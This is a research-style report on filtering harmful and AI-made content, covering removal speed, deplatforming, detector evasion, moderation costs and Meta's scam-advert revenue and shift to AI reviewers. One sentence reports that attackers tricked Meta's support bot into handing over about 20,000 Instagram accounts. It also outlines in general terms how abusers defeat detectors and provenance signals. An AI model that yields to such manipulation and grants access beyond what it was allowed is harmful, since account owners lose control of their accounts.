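The simulation is probably too pessimistic about YouTube. It applies the same network, built from Twitter data, to every platform, although YouTube videos attract viewers for much longer than Twitter posts do. If a video gets half of its engagement in the first 8.8 days, removing it after 12 days, YouTube's average for hate speech, would still prevent about 39% of its engagement. The simulation also leaves out posts recommended from accounts that a user doesn't follow, which make up much of a TikTok feed.

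The simulation also assumes, for simplicity, that all illegal posts are equally appealing and equally easy to detect. If people share illegal content more eagerly than other content, delay does more damage than the simulation suggests. People probably share a convincing fake of a politician more readily than an image of child abuse, so the error is unlikely to be the same for every kind of harm.

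### Deadlines that start too late

To speed up removal, many laws set a deadline that starts when someone complains. Most platforms reported a median response time of less than 24 hours for 2024. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the removal delay in the EU database comes before anyone has reported or detected the post, and these deadlines cannot shorten that period.

Under the exponential model, a removal deadline achieves little if the complaint is late. Each figure is the share of a post's engagement that removal would prevent.

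| Complaint arrives | Removed at once | Removed 24 hours later | Removed 48 hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour after posting | 93% | 15% | 2% |
| 20 hours after posting | 22% | 3% | 0.5% |

Actual posts keep getting views for longer, so the smallest figures are probably too low. But a platform that met a 48-hour limit, like the one in the US Take It Down Act, would rarely prevent many of the early views on a fast-moving feed. It could still stop people from finding the post later, which may matter a great deal to someone pictured in it.

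Responses to complaints can also be far slower than the platforms' medians suggest. INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* describes how the Slovak association digiQ tested platforms' handling of reports of illegal hate speech. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess reports made through the channel for ordinary users. TikTok took half an hour, but nearly 80% of the content stayed online. When digiQ used the channels reserved for expert organisations, platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content. These results come from one group's reports in one country, but they show that a fast decision is not much use if it usually leaves illegal content online.

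According to *Online Hate Moderation* (Szczepanski, 2026), platforms across the EU removed 60.6% of the content reported in the 2025 check of the code of conduct on hate speech, down from roughly 64% in 2022. They also made fewer swift removals.

Shorter deadlines also leave less time to check whether a post is illegal. Platforms that can be fined for removing a post late, but not for removing a lawful one, have a reason to delete anything doubtful. France's Constitutional Council struck down a 24-hour rule in 2020, partly because it left no time to wait for a judge's ruling. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on illegal content "expeditiously" but sets no fixed deadline.

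The main advantage of automatic filters over a reporting system is that they can act before anyone complains. To use that advantage fully, a platform has to let the software remove posts without waiting for human review and accept the resulting mistakes.

### Slowing a post while someone checks it

A platform can also limit a post's spread until a reviewer has looked at it. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) compared this with outright removal in a simulation based on 10.5 million tweets about false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election.

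Stopping all posts about a story within 30 minutes reduced the number of posts by 94%, while stopping them after four hours reduced it by 56%. Instead making the story 10% less likely to spread from the four-hour mark, for example by recommending it less, still reduced the number by 45%.

Such a small change can have a large effect because it applies again at every round of sharing. Suppose each round produces 1.2 times as many posts as the one before. After ten rounds, one post has become about 32 in total. If the change cuts that multiplier by 10%, to 1.08, the total is about 17, or 48% fewer.

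As with labels, a platform needs less evidence to slow a post's spread than to delete it, so it can act earlier. This would suit a video that a classifier flags but only a person can confirm as fake. Goldstein and colleagues similarly suggest that Facebook recommend new posts less quickly, or have people check the few that are about to go viral.

The large effects in the simulation require the platform to act on every misleading story. When the platform acted on only a fifth of them, both removal and slowing achieved much less, so a fast response does not make up for missing most of the stories.

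### Does less exposure mean less harm offline?

Nearly all the research on this question, including most studies of removal speed, concerns material made by people rather than AI. A feed probably distributes an AI-made picture much like any other, but the offline effects may be less similar. The best studies of those effects are about violence against refugees, which depends partly on how people organise and encourage one another. A scam advert harms whoever sees it and pays, so preventing views reduces the harm more directly.

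Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, found that when anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook rose, attacks on refugees in Germany rose most in municipalities with high social media use. This link disappeared during major Facebook and internet outages, which is good evidence that social media itself played a part, rather than only some other feature of those places. But an outage cuts off all content at once, so it does not show what happens when a platform removes only the worst posts.

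Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) allows a closer test. It became law in autumn 2017 and threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful content promptly after a complaint, within 24 hours in clear cases. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) examined what followed in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*.

The researchers scored tweets containing the German word for "refugee" with software that estimates how many people would find a text offensive. Among the users who had posted the most offensive tweets before the law, the average score fell by 19% compared with other users. The researchers could collect only tweets that were still online, so the fall combines the removal of old posts with any change in what people wrote.

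To measure offline effects, the researchers compared 4,466 municipalities from 2016 to 2019, using records of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents, most of them damage to refugees' homes. If the law worked by reducing exposure to hate, it should have had the largest effect where exposure had been highest. They measured exposure by the number of local Facebook users, relative to population, who had interacted with the page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). For each additional standard deviation of exposure, incidents fell by 1% after the law.

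This effect is small, and it reflects only the difference between more and less exposed places. If the law reduced violence equally everywhere, the comparison would not show it. To estimate the national effect, the researchers built a "synthetic Germany", a weighted mixture of 21 other countries that matched Germany's record of hate crime before the law. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes per year than this mixture.

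The municipal result is more convincing than the national one. Exposed and less exposed municipalities had followed similar trends before the law, and the result held when the researchers controlled for AfD votes, internet access and the number of refugees. But attacks were already falling as the refugee crisis eased, and they might have fallen faster where hostility had been strongest even without the law. More than half of the municipalities had no recorded incidents throughout the period, which makes a percentage change hard to interpret. The national estimate depends on one country's change in law and on crime records that countries keep differently.

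The researchers also found that the effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, while a large household survey showed no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. The law may therefore have made attacks harder to organise without making users less hostile. If so, removing calls to action may prevent more attacks than removing insults.

Even if the estimates are right, they do not measure the effect of automatic filtering, because the law relied heavily on users' complaints and may also have frightened some people into posting less hate. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, still consider the law a success, but recommend that moderation rules be narrow and follow existing law. They also suggest using language models to soften hateful posts instead of removing them.

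Randomised experiments can separate the effects of moderation from those of other changes, but so far they have measured behaviour online. *The Economics of Content Moderation* (Jiménez-Durán, 2021) describes two such experiments. In the first, Jiménez-Durán collected 6,000 hateful tweets, nearly all containing slurs about disability, and reported a random half of them to Twitter the day after they appeared. Reporting raised the share that Twitter removed within three weeks by 1.4 percentage points, from about 2% to 3.5%.

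Users whose tweets were reported did not become significantly less active or less hateful, but the people they had replied to spent 10% more time on Twitter, or about ten extra minutes a week. This suggests that moderation can benefit the targets of hateful tweets even when it doesn't change how the people posting them behave.

The size of that benefit is hard to explain. If only the extra removals mattered, an average rise of 10% would mean that each person affected became about eight times as active. Twitter also told Jiménez-Durán that it had found violations in another 6.6% of the reported accounts where no penalty was visible. Even if hidden penalties in all those cases also helped the targets, each penalty would have had to more than double the target's activity. Some of the result may be chance, or the effect of penalties that nobody outside Twitter could detect. Because the reports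 came a day late, the experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of removing a tweet before its target has read it.

Showing people less toxic content may change their behaviour more than punishing them for posting it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, ran a field experiment that reduced users' exposure to toxic content. According to a summary by Jiménez Durán and colleagues, those users became less likely to post such content themselves, but also used the platforms less by several measures.

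Large-scale removal can also have mixed results. Twitter removed 70,000 accounts on 8 January 2021, two days after the Capitol riot. According to *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the vaccine-sceptical groups affected became less active, but their posts became more viral and the quality of their information fell. The study compared these groups with their own earlier trends and with pro-vaccine groups, so the arrival of the vaccines could have caused some of the change.

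In Jiménez-Durán's second experiment, 3,000 American Twitter users said how much money they would want to give up social media for a week. Some had learned that Twitter acted on 3.6% of hateful tweets, and others that it acted on 9.1%. The figures differed because the researcher defined hate more strictly for one than for the other. The average answer was about $34 in both groups, so users apparently did not value the platforms more when they believed that moderation was stricter. But a refugee whose home is attacked may not use Twitter, and the survey would not measure that person's loss.

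## What happens when people evade the filter or go elsewhere?

When an advertising network blocks the fake Ben Fogle clip, the fraudster can alter it, make another with a tool that leaves no provenance signal, submit it from a new account, or take it to a different service or a private channel. Altering the clip can defeat fingerprints, classifiers and watermarks, but the network can still notice a suspicious account. If the fraudster opens a new account to get round a suspension, the network can still match the clip to a fingerprint already on a list. Moving elsewhere avoids all of the network's checks, but the fraudster loses the network's audience.

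### Altering the material

Simulated sharing on social media badly weakened video detectors, and ordinary processing does the same to many image detectors. In *REALIS* (2026), a benchmark for AI image detection, many detectors that did well on clean images came close to random guessing after ordinary processing.

After images were processed, conventional detectors generally missed more AI-made ones and also flagged more real ones. A vision-language model, which handles pictures and text together, missed fewer AI-made images, but only because it became more likely to label any image AI-made, and it got worse at telling AI-made images from real ones.

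Some detectors lose much less accuracy. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compared several on sets of at most 300 images and found average accuracy losses from about 1% to 28%. The detector introduced in *Reading, Not Adapting* (2026) fell only from about 90% to 86% accuracy under the strongest degradation tested on Chameleon, the collection of highly realistic AI images that Meta's team also used. Another detector, DDA, fell from about 82% to 74%. DDA did better under the same degradation on another collection, so a buyer could not choose between the two based on one test.

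These image tests used fixed, ordinary kinds of damage. Someone trying to evade a detector can choose whatever works best against it, so the losses would probably be larger.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors missed more than 96% of AI-rewritten scientific abstracts after software designed to disguise AI text had altered them. In Epoch AI's test, which simply asked for an imitation of a writer, detectors missed only 10% to 18% of passages. Yet Pangram flagged 64–80% of abstracts that people had written and AI had only refined, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. Those flags are mistakes only if the rules allow such help. Either way, a gatekeeper that removed flagged text would punish open use of AI far more often than concealed use.

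Evasion of provenance signals has been measured less thoroughly. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young and colleagues, 2026) modelled 60 combinations of metadata, watermarks and fingerprints under realistic attacks, and only 20 allowed high-confidence authentication, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. Those 20 required either a valid signed record that matched the file or a watermark that led to such a record. Because the combinations are scenarios rather than a sample of real files, the result does not show what share of files a platform could authenticate.

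### Determined and careless abusers

Accuracy on ordinary uploads also overstates a filter's strength because a determined abuser can try again. If a filter catches each attempt with probability *r*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is 1 − *r*^*k*. If the abuser loses an account with each failure, they lose an average of *r*/(1 − *r*) accounts before the first success.

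| Recall per attempt | Chance that at least one of ten gets through | Average accounts lost before the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 1 |
| 90% | 65% | 9 |
| 99% | 10% | 99 |

Real attempts are not independent. Versions of one clip resemble each other, so a filter that catches one will often catch the next, but the abuser can learn from each rejection.

A filter that determined people can beat may still stop most of the harm if most abusers are careless. Suppose careless people upload 80 of every 100 harmful items and determined abusers upload the other 20. If the filter catches 90% of the first group's items and 10% of the second's, it stops 74 in all. Determined abusers uploaded 18 of the 26 it misses, so anyone who studies only those 26 will underestimate the filter. If half the careless uploads came instead from people who had learned to evade the filter, it would stop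 only 42. The filter also prevents a smaller share of the harm if determined abusers do more damage per item, as a professional fraud network might.

Some evidence suggests that small obstacles deter many people. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) analysed the leaked database of VDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, VDOS stopped using regulated payment firms and turned to Bitcoin. Customers who had paid through regulated firms were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin, although they could still have bought the service that way. They were customers of a criminal business, not people trying to get an image past a filter, but they also had a way around the obstacle.

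### Unmarked tools and new accounts

People can evade a platform's check for provenance signals by using an open-weight model that adds none, which leaves the platform to rely on classifiers and account signals. Rescorla suggests that better ways to show where legitimate content came from might reduce the risk of AI-made disinformation. A newspaper could sign its photographs so that readers could check a disputed one. This would not have helped Mark much, because he had no reason to check the deepfake he watched for a signature.

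New accounts can be very cheap. In the early 2010s, about $5,000 bought 120,000 fake Twitter accounts, or roughly four cents each. Twitter then suspended millions of accounts that the sellers had registered in bulk. Immediately afterwards, 90% of newly bought accounts arrived already suspended. Two weeks later the figure had fallen to 50%, and prices had not changed.

At four cents each, the nine accounts lost to a filter with 90% recall would cost less than 40 cents. If the network verified advertisers' identities, and each false identity cost $50, losing nine accounts would cost $450. Even that might not deter the call centres in the Scam Empire files, whose victims lost about $8,600 each on average. It would deter them only if the network usually removed the advert before it earned back the cost of getting it through. Verification also burdens every honest advertiser.

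### When users move, does the total fall?

When a platform closes a forum, activity there always falls to zero. To find out whether the closure reduced harmful activity or only displaced it, researchers have to add up activity on every service the members might have moved to.

Suppose 1,000 people write 10,000 posts a day on a forum, and 300 keen members write 6,000 of them. After the platform closes the forum, only the keen members move to a new site, where each writes 15 posts a day instead of 20. Posts on the original platform fall by 100%, but total posts across both sites fall by 55%, to 4,500. Average posts per member rise from 10 to 15, which could look like growing fanaticism even though every remaining member posts less.

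*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017), an early study, examined Reddit's 2015 bans of r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and the racist forum r/CoonTown. More members than expected stopped using Reddit, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The other forums they joined did not become significantly more hateful. The researchers concluded that the bans had worked for Reddit, but acknowledged that they might have moved the behaviour to other sites.

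The 80% figure may be too high even for Reddit. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that the earlier analysis included posts in the banned forums, so part of the fall followed automatically from closing them. Excluding such posts, they found that after Reddit banned about 2,000 forums in June 2020, members of those forums used about 20% fewer slurs elsewhere on Reddit, while the most active members wrote 10% more comments. They found no sign that members had rebuilt the forums on Reddit, and they infer that few moved to other platforms. But their data cover only Reddit, and people can become active on another site without leaving Reddit.

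Studies that follow communities to new platforms have usually found less activity there. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* compared activity on Reddit in the six months before a ban with activity on Voat, a similar site with looser rules, in the six months after. Both r/fatpeoplehate and r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, were generally less active on Voat.

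*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two Reddit communities that set up their own websites. Reddit had stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting, and had banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of relationships. After the moves, daily posts fell by 55% for the r/The_Donald community and 73% for the r/Incels community. Both also attracted fewer newcomers.

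Posts per active user rose by 31% and 123%, for much the same reason as in the invented example. Users matched by name across the two sites had been unusually active on Reddit and typically posted less after moving, by about 43% for The_Donald and 31% for Incels. Someone who moved to Telegram instead would have seemed to have stopped posting, so the total may have fallen by less than these figures suggest.

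The_Donald also became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as "leftists", the share that software rated as toxic rose by 42% right after the move, then slowly declined. If the number of such posts fell by 55%, like posts in general, the number of toxic ones would still have fallen by about 36%, but the people who remained saw a higher proportion of toxic posts about these targets. The researchers found no significant change in toxicity among the Incels.

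A smaller group can also affect the site it left. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022) found that people active on both Reddit and a fringe site brought antisocial behaviour back to Reddit, and that the effect grew with time and with how much they wrote on the fringe site. But after Reddit banned two anti-feminist forums, more of their members joined a community for people leaving such movements, according to *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025).

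Measures that don't depend on any one platform avoid the need to guess where people went. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 bans of 101 influencers, comparing those who had been banned with others who were banned later. A year after a ban, Google searches for the influencer were 63% lower than expected and views of their Wikipedia page were 43% lower. The effect was much weaker for the best-known third of influencers. Searches are a good measure of public curiosity, but they can miss loyal followers who already subscribe to an influencer's Telegram channel and don't need to search.

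Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, is the clearest case where users' total activity on fringe social media did not fall after they lost a platform. Amazon stopped hosting Parler on 11 January 2021, and it stayed offline for over six weeks. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared Parler users with similar people who used other fringe sites, using panels of people who had agreed to let a research company track their devices.

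| Change in the chance of using a service on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 percentage points | −17.6 percentage points |
| Other fringe services | +10.9 percentage points | +15.9 percentage points |
| All fringe services together | No significant change | No significant change |

Unlike the Reddit studies, this one covered people who only read or watched, and it included ten other services, including Telegram. It also took place in the unusual weeks after the Capitol riot. Parler's users had close substitutes, which may explain more of the difference than the method does. A Reddit forum that moves to its own website loses the Reddit users who might have come across it, whereas Parler's users were already on a fringe service and could open an account on another.

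These people had all chosen to join the communities they followed, whereas victims of a scam advert did not choose to see it and will not look for it after a network blocks it. The fraudster has to find them again, so how much fraud moves elsewhere depends mainly on whether another service offers as many potential victims at a similar price.

### Encrypted and private channels

In ordinary messaging, the service's server handles a readable copy of every message. With end-to-end encryption, only the participants' devices have the keys to decrypt messages, so hash matching and classifiers on the server cannot screen the content, however accurate they are.

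Telegram does not encrypt its ordinary groups end to end, even private ones, so the company could inspect them if it chose to. WhatsApp encrypts its groups end to end and cannot read their messages, even in groups with hundreds of members.

The operator of an encrypted service can still act on reports, because the recipient's phone holds a readable copy of the message that the app can send to the company when the recipient reports it. This depends on someone in the conversation objecting to the message. If each member independently had a 1% chance of reporting a harmful message, a group of ten would produce at least one report about 10% of the time, and a group of 500 would do so more than 99% of the time. In a small group whose members joined to share abusive images, each member's chance of reporting may be close to zero. Fraud victims have a strong reason to report, but often only after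 they have lost the money.

The operator can usually still tell how old an account is, how many strangers it contacts and how many of them block it. A newly registered number that messages thousands of people looks suspicious whatever the messages contain. The app can also limit how many chats a user may forward a message to, which slows its spread without anyone reading it. These measures work much better against mass fraud than against a few people who know each other.

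Another possibility is client-side scanning, in which software on the sender's phone checks a picture before encryption. This would restore hash matching, but it would also inspect private messages, and whoever controlled the hash list could add lawful material to it. Determined abusers could move to an app that did not scan.

### When a chokepoint holds

A chokepoint is hard to evade when it has few substitutes, getting back in is expensive, and its operator is willing to act. In the spam trade that Levchenko and colleagues studied, the banks met the first two conditions, but it isn't clear that they were willing to act.

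The 76 purchases with known payment details went through only 13 banks, whereas spammers could choose among about 900 accredited domain registrars. Changing banks was expensive as well as slow, because intermediaries withheld part of a seller's income and could keep it if problems arose.

The sellers' banks had little reason to turn them away, and the goods may not even have been illegal in the countries where some of those banks operated. Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed acting through the customers' banks. American banks that issue credit cards could refuse certain kinds of payment to the banks that served spammers. With a few test purchases, they could update their list of those banks faster than a seller could open a new account. American card issuers had already done something similar with online gambling, but the researchers did not test the idea on spam.

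Brand owners soon tried a different form of pressure, complaining to the card networks about individual merchant accounts. Of 48 accounts that went out of use after such complaints in 2011 and 2012, the seller moved to another bank in 33 cases and stayed with the same bank in five. In the other ten, or 21%, no later test purchase succeeded, compared with 18% for accounts that went out of use without a complaint. The complaints therefore mostly made sellers move, but moving could cost a seller more than $1 million in withheld funds. Sellers of counterfeit software suffered badly because brand owners kept complaining about them as they changed banks, and some closed, at least for a time.

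Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) raised two objections at the time of the original study. Spammers had recovered from major setbacks before, and much spam did not sell anything directly. The second objection matters more for AI misuse, because a payment firm has no leverage over someone who isn't trying to collect money.

*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) reports that Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organising harassment, lost the services of Visa, Mastercard and PayPal in 2016 with no overall effect on its activity. In August 2022 a Canadian transgender activist whom its members had targeted began a campaign against the companies that kept it online. Within weeks, several firms that protected the forum from cyberattacks, including Cloudflare, dropped it, and some of the world's largest internet carriers later refused to carry its traffic.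 The forum went down completely for about a week in September and again in October.

Kiwi Farms came back because its administrator kept control of the site and found other companies willing to carry it, but activity, users and traffic had all fallen by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users had left, while half the core members remained, and newcomers became more toxic during their first few weeks. Some activity also moved to Telegram. MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes, closed in 2025 after losing a single service provider. The outcome can therefore depend on how hard the owners try to return. Vu and colleagues doubt that a series of court orders against individual providers would do much against a community like Kiwi Farms unless the authorities could also arrest or otherwise deter the people who run it.

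## What does filtering cost, and do gatekeepers have reason to pay?

A chokepoint is only useful if the company that runs it is willing to act, and acting costs money. Software can check a post for a small fraction of a cent, while review by a person can cost more than half a dollar. For an advertising network, the largest cost may be the revenue it loses by rejecting fraudsters' adverts.

### The cost of computing

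Meta ran its detector of AI-made content on four H100 nodes, which are servers built around Nvidia's H100 chips, as Yang and colleagues report. The detector checked posts with more than 500 views, which came to millions a day. The researchers do not give the cost, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose each node has eight chips, each chip costs $2.50 an hour, and the detector checks five million posts a day. Then:

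32 chips × 24 hours × $2.50 = $1,920 a day

$1,920 ÷ 5,000,000 posts = about 0.04 cents a post

That is roughly $700,000 a year. Even if a chip cost $5 an hour and the detector checked only two million posts a day, the cost would be only about 0.2 cents a post. The estimate leaves out the cost of engineers, the original training and regular retraining on new posts.

Meta keeps costs low by using a small model, giving it one frame of each video and skipping posts with fewer than 500 views. If people post 300 billion items a quarter on Facebook and Instagram, running the detector on all of them would cost about $115 million a quarter, although plain text should be cheaper to check than pictures. The view threshold avoids most of that expense, but the detector can't flag a post until it has at least 500 views.

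### Why people cost more

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of having people and AI models review the same videos. The researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing beside unsuitable videos. Professional reviewers watched up to a minute of each of 1,500 social media videos. They checked a third for drugs, alcohol and tobacco, another third for death, injury and war, and the rest for children's content. Their time cost $974, or about 65 cents a video.

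| Reviewer | Cost per video | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65 cents | 98% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 31 cents | 87% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 28 cents | 94% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.8 cents | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.8 cents | 87% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.7 cents | 92% | 85% |

The cheapest model cost about a fortieth as much as the human reviewers but made more mistakes. The comparison probably favors the reviewers, because the researchers judged the models against the reviewers' own labels, after a senior colleague had checked a sample. These models are also well behind current ones. Comparing 65 cents with Meta's 0.04 cents would exaggerate the difference between people and software, since Meta's detector checks a single frame for only one thing.

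A platform can save money by having software check everything and people check only what the software flags. In the invented advertising network described earlier, the filter flagged 1,790 of 100,000 adverts. Scanning all the adverts at 0.04 cents each costs about $40. Having people review the flagged ones at 65 cents each costs about $1,160, including $640 for honest adverts flagged by mistake. Having people review every advert would cost $65,000. A more precise filter therefore saves far more on reviewers than it is likely to add in computing costs.

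Appeals add another round of review. EU users appealed 165 million moderation decisions in two years. If a person reviewed each appeal, and each took as long as reviewing one of Zefr's videos, the work would cost the platforms about $107 million in total. Software could decide appeals for much less, but it might repeat the mistake that led to the appeal.

Filtering also burdens reviewers and honest users. Reviewers often see disturbing material, and Levi and colleagues cite research documenting harm to their well-being. Software can reduce that exposure, but people still have to label the examples it learns from. Honest users lose time and reach. If a day's delay costs each of the 990 wrongly flagged advertisers $20 in profit, they lose $19,800 in total, 17 times what the network spends on reviewers.

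### Meta replaces its reviewers

Meta is now giving much of its human review work to AI. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside vendors as it deployed more advanced systems, RTÉ reports. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists the consulting company Accenture among the firms Meta has paid to review posts.

Language models had taken over half of Meta's review tasks by June, and the company wanted to raise that to 90% by the end of the year, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The 90% refers to tasks rather than staff, as the headline has it, so the share of staff who lose their jobs could be different. It also applies only to certain types of content, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead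 of human reviewers*.

The change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, another account of the same report. Meta denies that cost is the reason. It cites its own tests, in which the models made fewer errors than reviewers and caught more violations. It also expects the models to handle satire and changing slang better than older classifiers. Meta's staff still write the rules and train and evaluate the systems, according to the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

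Nobody outside Meta has confirmed the improvement. Meta's Oversight Board is concerned about systematic errors that could affect millions of decisions, according to the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026). One human reviewer's misunderstanding affects only that person's cases, but a model can repeat the same mistake everywhere. In the Zefr test, all six models classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, so using another of them to check the first would not have helped.

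Hackers have already tricked another of Meta's AI systems, its customer support bot, into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts, Hutchinson reports. That bot did not moderate posts, but language models that do can be manipulated too.

### Filtering that attracts users

Some filtering can earn a company more than it costs. In the trial of its detector, Meta showed new users and "marginal" users (presumably people who visit only occasionally) fewer posts from accounts that relied heavily on AI. After six weeks, views among marginal users were 0.21% higher than without the change, and sessions among young adults worldwide were 0.22% higher.

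These gains are small, but so is the computing bill. Yang and colleagues do not report revenue. If the people affected bring in 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, and revenue rises in line with use, a 0.2% gain would be worth about $3.3 million a year, nearly five times the estimated cost of the chips. The engineers' salaries could use up much of that, but the filter would probably still pay for itself.

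However, the trial exempted creators with high engagement, so Meta avoided the most expensive consequences of filtering. The trial also covered AI-made posts in general, many of which were probably harmless but dull. Removing posts that bore users is good for business, but removing a scam advert means losing the money someone pays the platform to show it.

### Filtering that loses revenue

The best evidence on that conflict comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained and reported on in late 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes those articles in its collection of the prize-winning work. The amounts below are Meta's internal estimates.

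| What Meta estimated | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2024 revenue from adverts for scams and banned goods | $16 billion, or 10.1% of revenue |
| Annual revenue from the scam adverts with the clearest signs of fraud | $7 billion |
| Fines it expected over scam adverts | Up to $1 billion |
| Cost of verifying every advertiser | About $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue |
| Cost if Europe and Britain made it liable for users' scam losses | Up to $9.3 billion |

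The first figure includes illegal gambling and banned medical products as well as fraud, and none of the figures separates AI-made adverts from others. On these estimates, Meta had little financial reason to verify every advertiser. The lost revenue could reach $7.9 billion a year at 2024 levels, on top of the $2 billion, while the expected fines were at most $1 billion. Liability for losses would have given Meta a much stronger reason to verify advertisers than the fines did.

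Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% probability of fraud. By the earlier formula, *C*/(*C* + *H*), that threshold makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as letting a fraudster continue. A ban can ruin a small business, so it should require more certainty than rejecting one advert. But if a system is well calibrated, nine in ten advertisers to which it assigns a 90% probability of fraud are fraudsters. Meta could have stopped adverts from advertisers with that rating until they proved who they were.

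Instead, Meta charged suspected fraudsters below the threshold more. Advertisers bid against one another for space, and these suspects had to pay a higher price to win. The "penalty bids" reduced the number of scam adverts while raising Meta's income from each one that still ran. Meta told Reuters that its tests had found fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue overall, so the policy was not simply a way to make more money. An honest advertiser that the software wrongly flagged would have paid the penalty too.

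Meta also limited how much revenue its enforcement team could lose. In the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers was not supposed to cost the company more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Losses from honest adverts blocked by mistake counted towards the limit. Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the adverts with the highest legal risk, so the team could have removed less than 4% of them by value before reaching the limit. Meta says the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

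Meta's handling of advertising from China suggests that its willingness to filter mattered at least as much as its technical ability. In 2024, about 19% of Meta's advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and dropped other measures that had worked in tests, and the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. The company says the team was always meant to be temporary and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had ordered staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

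Human review sometimes gave fraudsters more time. When software flagged an advert from one of Meta's large Chinese agencies, the advert kept running until a person checked it, which could take days or never happen. This protected honest customers from the software's mistakes, but Meta's staff recognised that scammers could reach a huge audience before anyone stopped them.

The price of reviewers does not explain all the inaction. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. At 65 cents each, reviewing those reports would cost $65,000 a week, or about $3.4 million a year. Even if each review took ten times as long and nine invalid reports arrived for every valid one, the cost would be about $340 million a year, a small fraction of Meta's revenue. Computing was also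 a constraint, despite its low price, because Meta had told safety staff to limit their use of it while the company put its resources into virtual reality and AI.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective picture and called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate adverts. He declined to give the corrected number. He said that Meta fights fraud because neither users nor honest advertisers want it, and that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That fall is evidence of progress, but people may also stop reporting scams if nothing happens when they do.

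Leaked documents can omit context, and one company's estimates are weak evidence about others. But Meta used these estimates to plan its spending, so it had good reason to make them carefully. Even if the true share of revenue were half what Meta estimated, the company would have earned about $8 billion a year from adverts it prohibits. Its incentives may since have changed, because the European Commission has preliminarily found Meta in breach of the EU's Digital Services Act over scam adverts. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be nearly $10 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue.

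### Services too small to build a filter

A large platform can spread the cost of a filter over billions of posts. Suppose a small engineering team costs $1 million a year. For a platform that checks five million posts a day, that adds about 0.05 cents to each check. For a forum that checks 5,000 a day, it adds 55 cents, almost as much as human review.

The forum would do better to buy the service. At the price of the cheapest Gemini model in the Zefr test, checking 5,000 short videos a day would cost about $34,000 a year. Running a free model can cost more than paying for a commercial one. The researchers ran Llama on a local machine and estimated its cost from Google's cloud prices. It was the most expensive model in the test, probably because it ran without the optimised systems that large providers use. A bought model may also be unsuitable, since general-purpose models missed about half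 or more of the difficult fake images in the VendorBench test.

Screening known material costs even less when services share a list of fingerprints of files they have already reviewed, using a free tool such as PDQ. If a hundred services split the cost of one 65-cent review, each pays less than a cent. But if a lawful picture is listed by mistake, all hundred could remove it. Somebody has to check entries and handle complaints, and each service has an incentive to use the list and leave that work to others.

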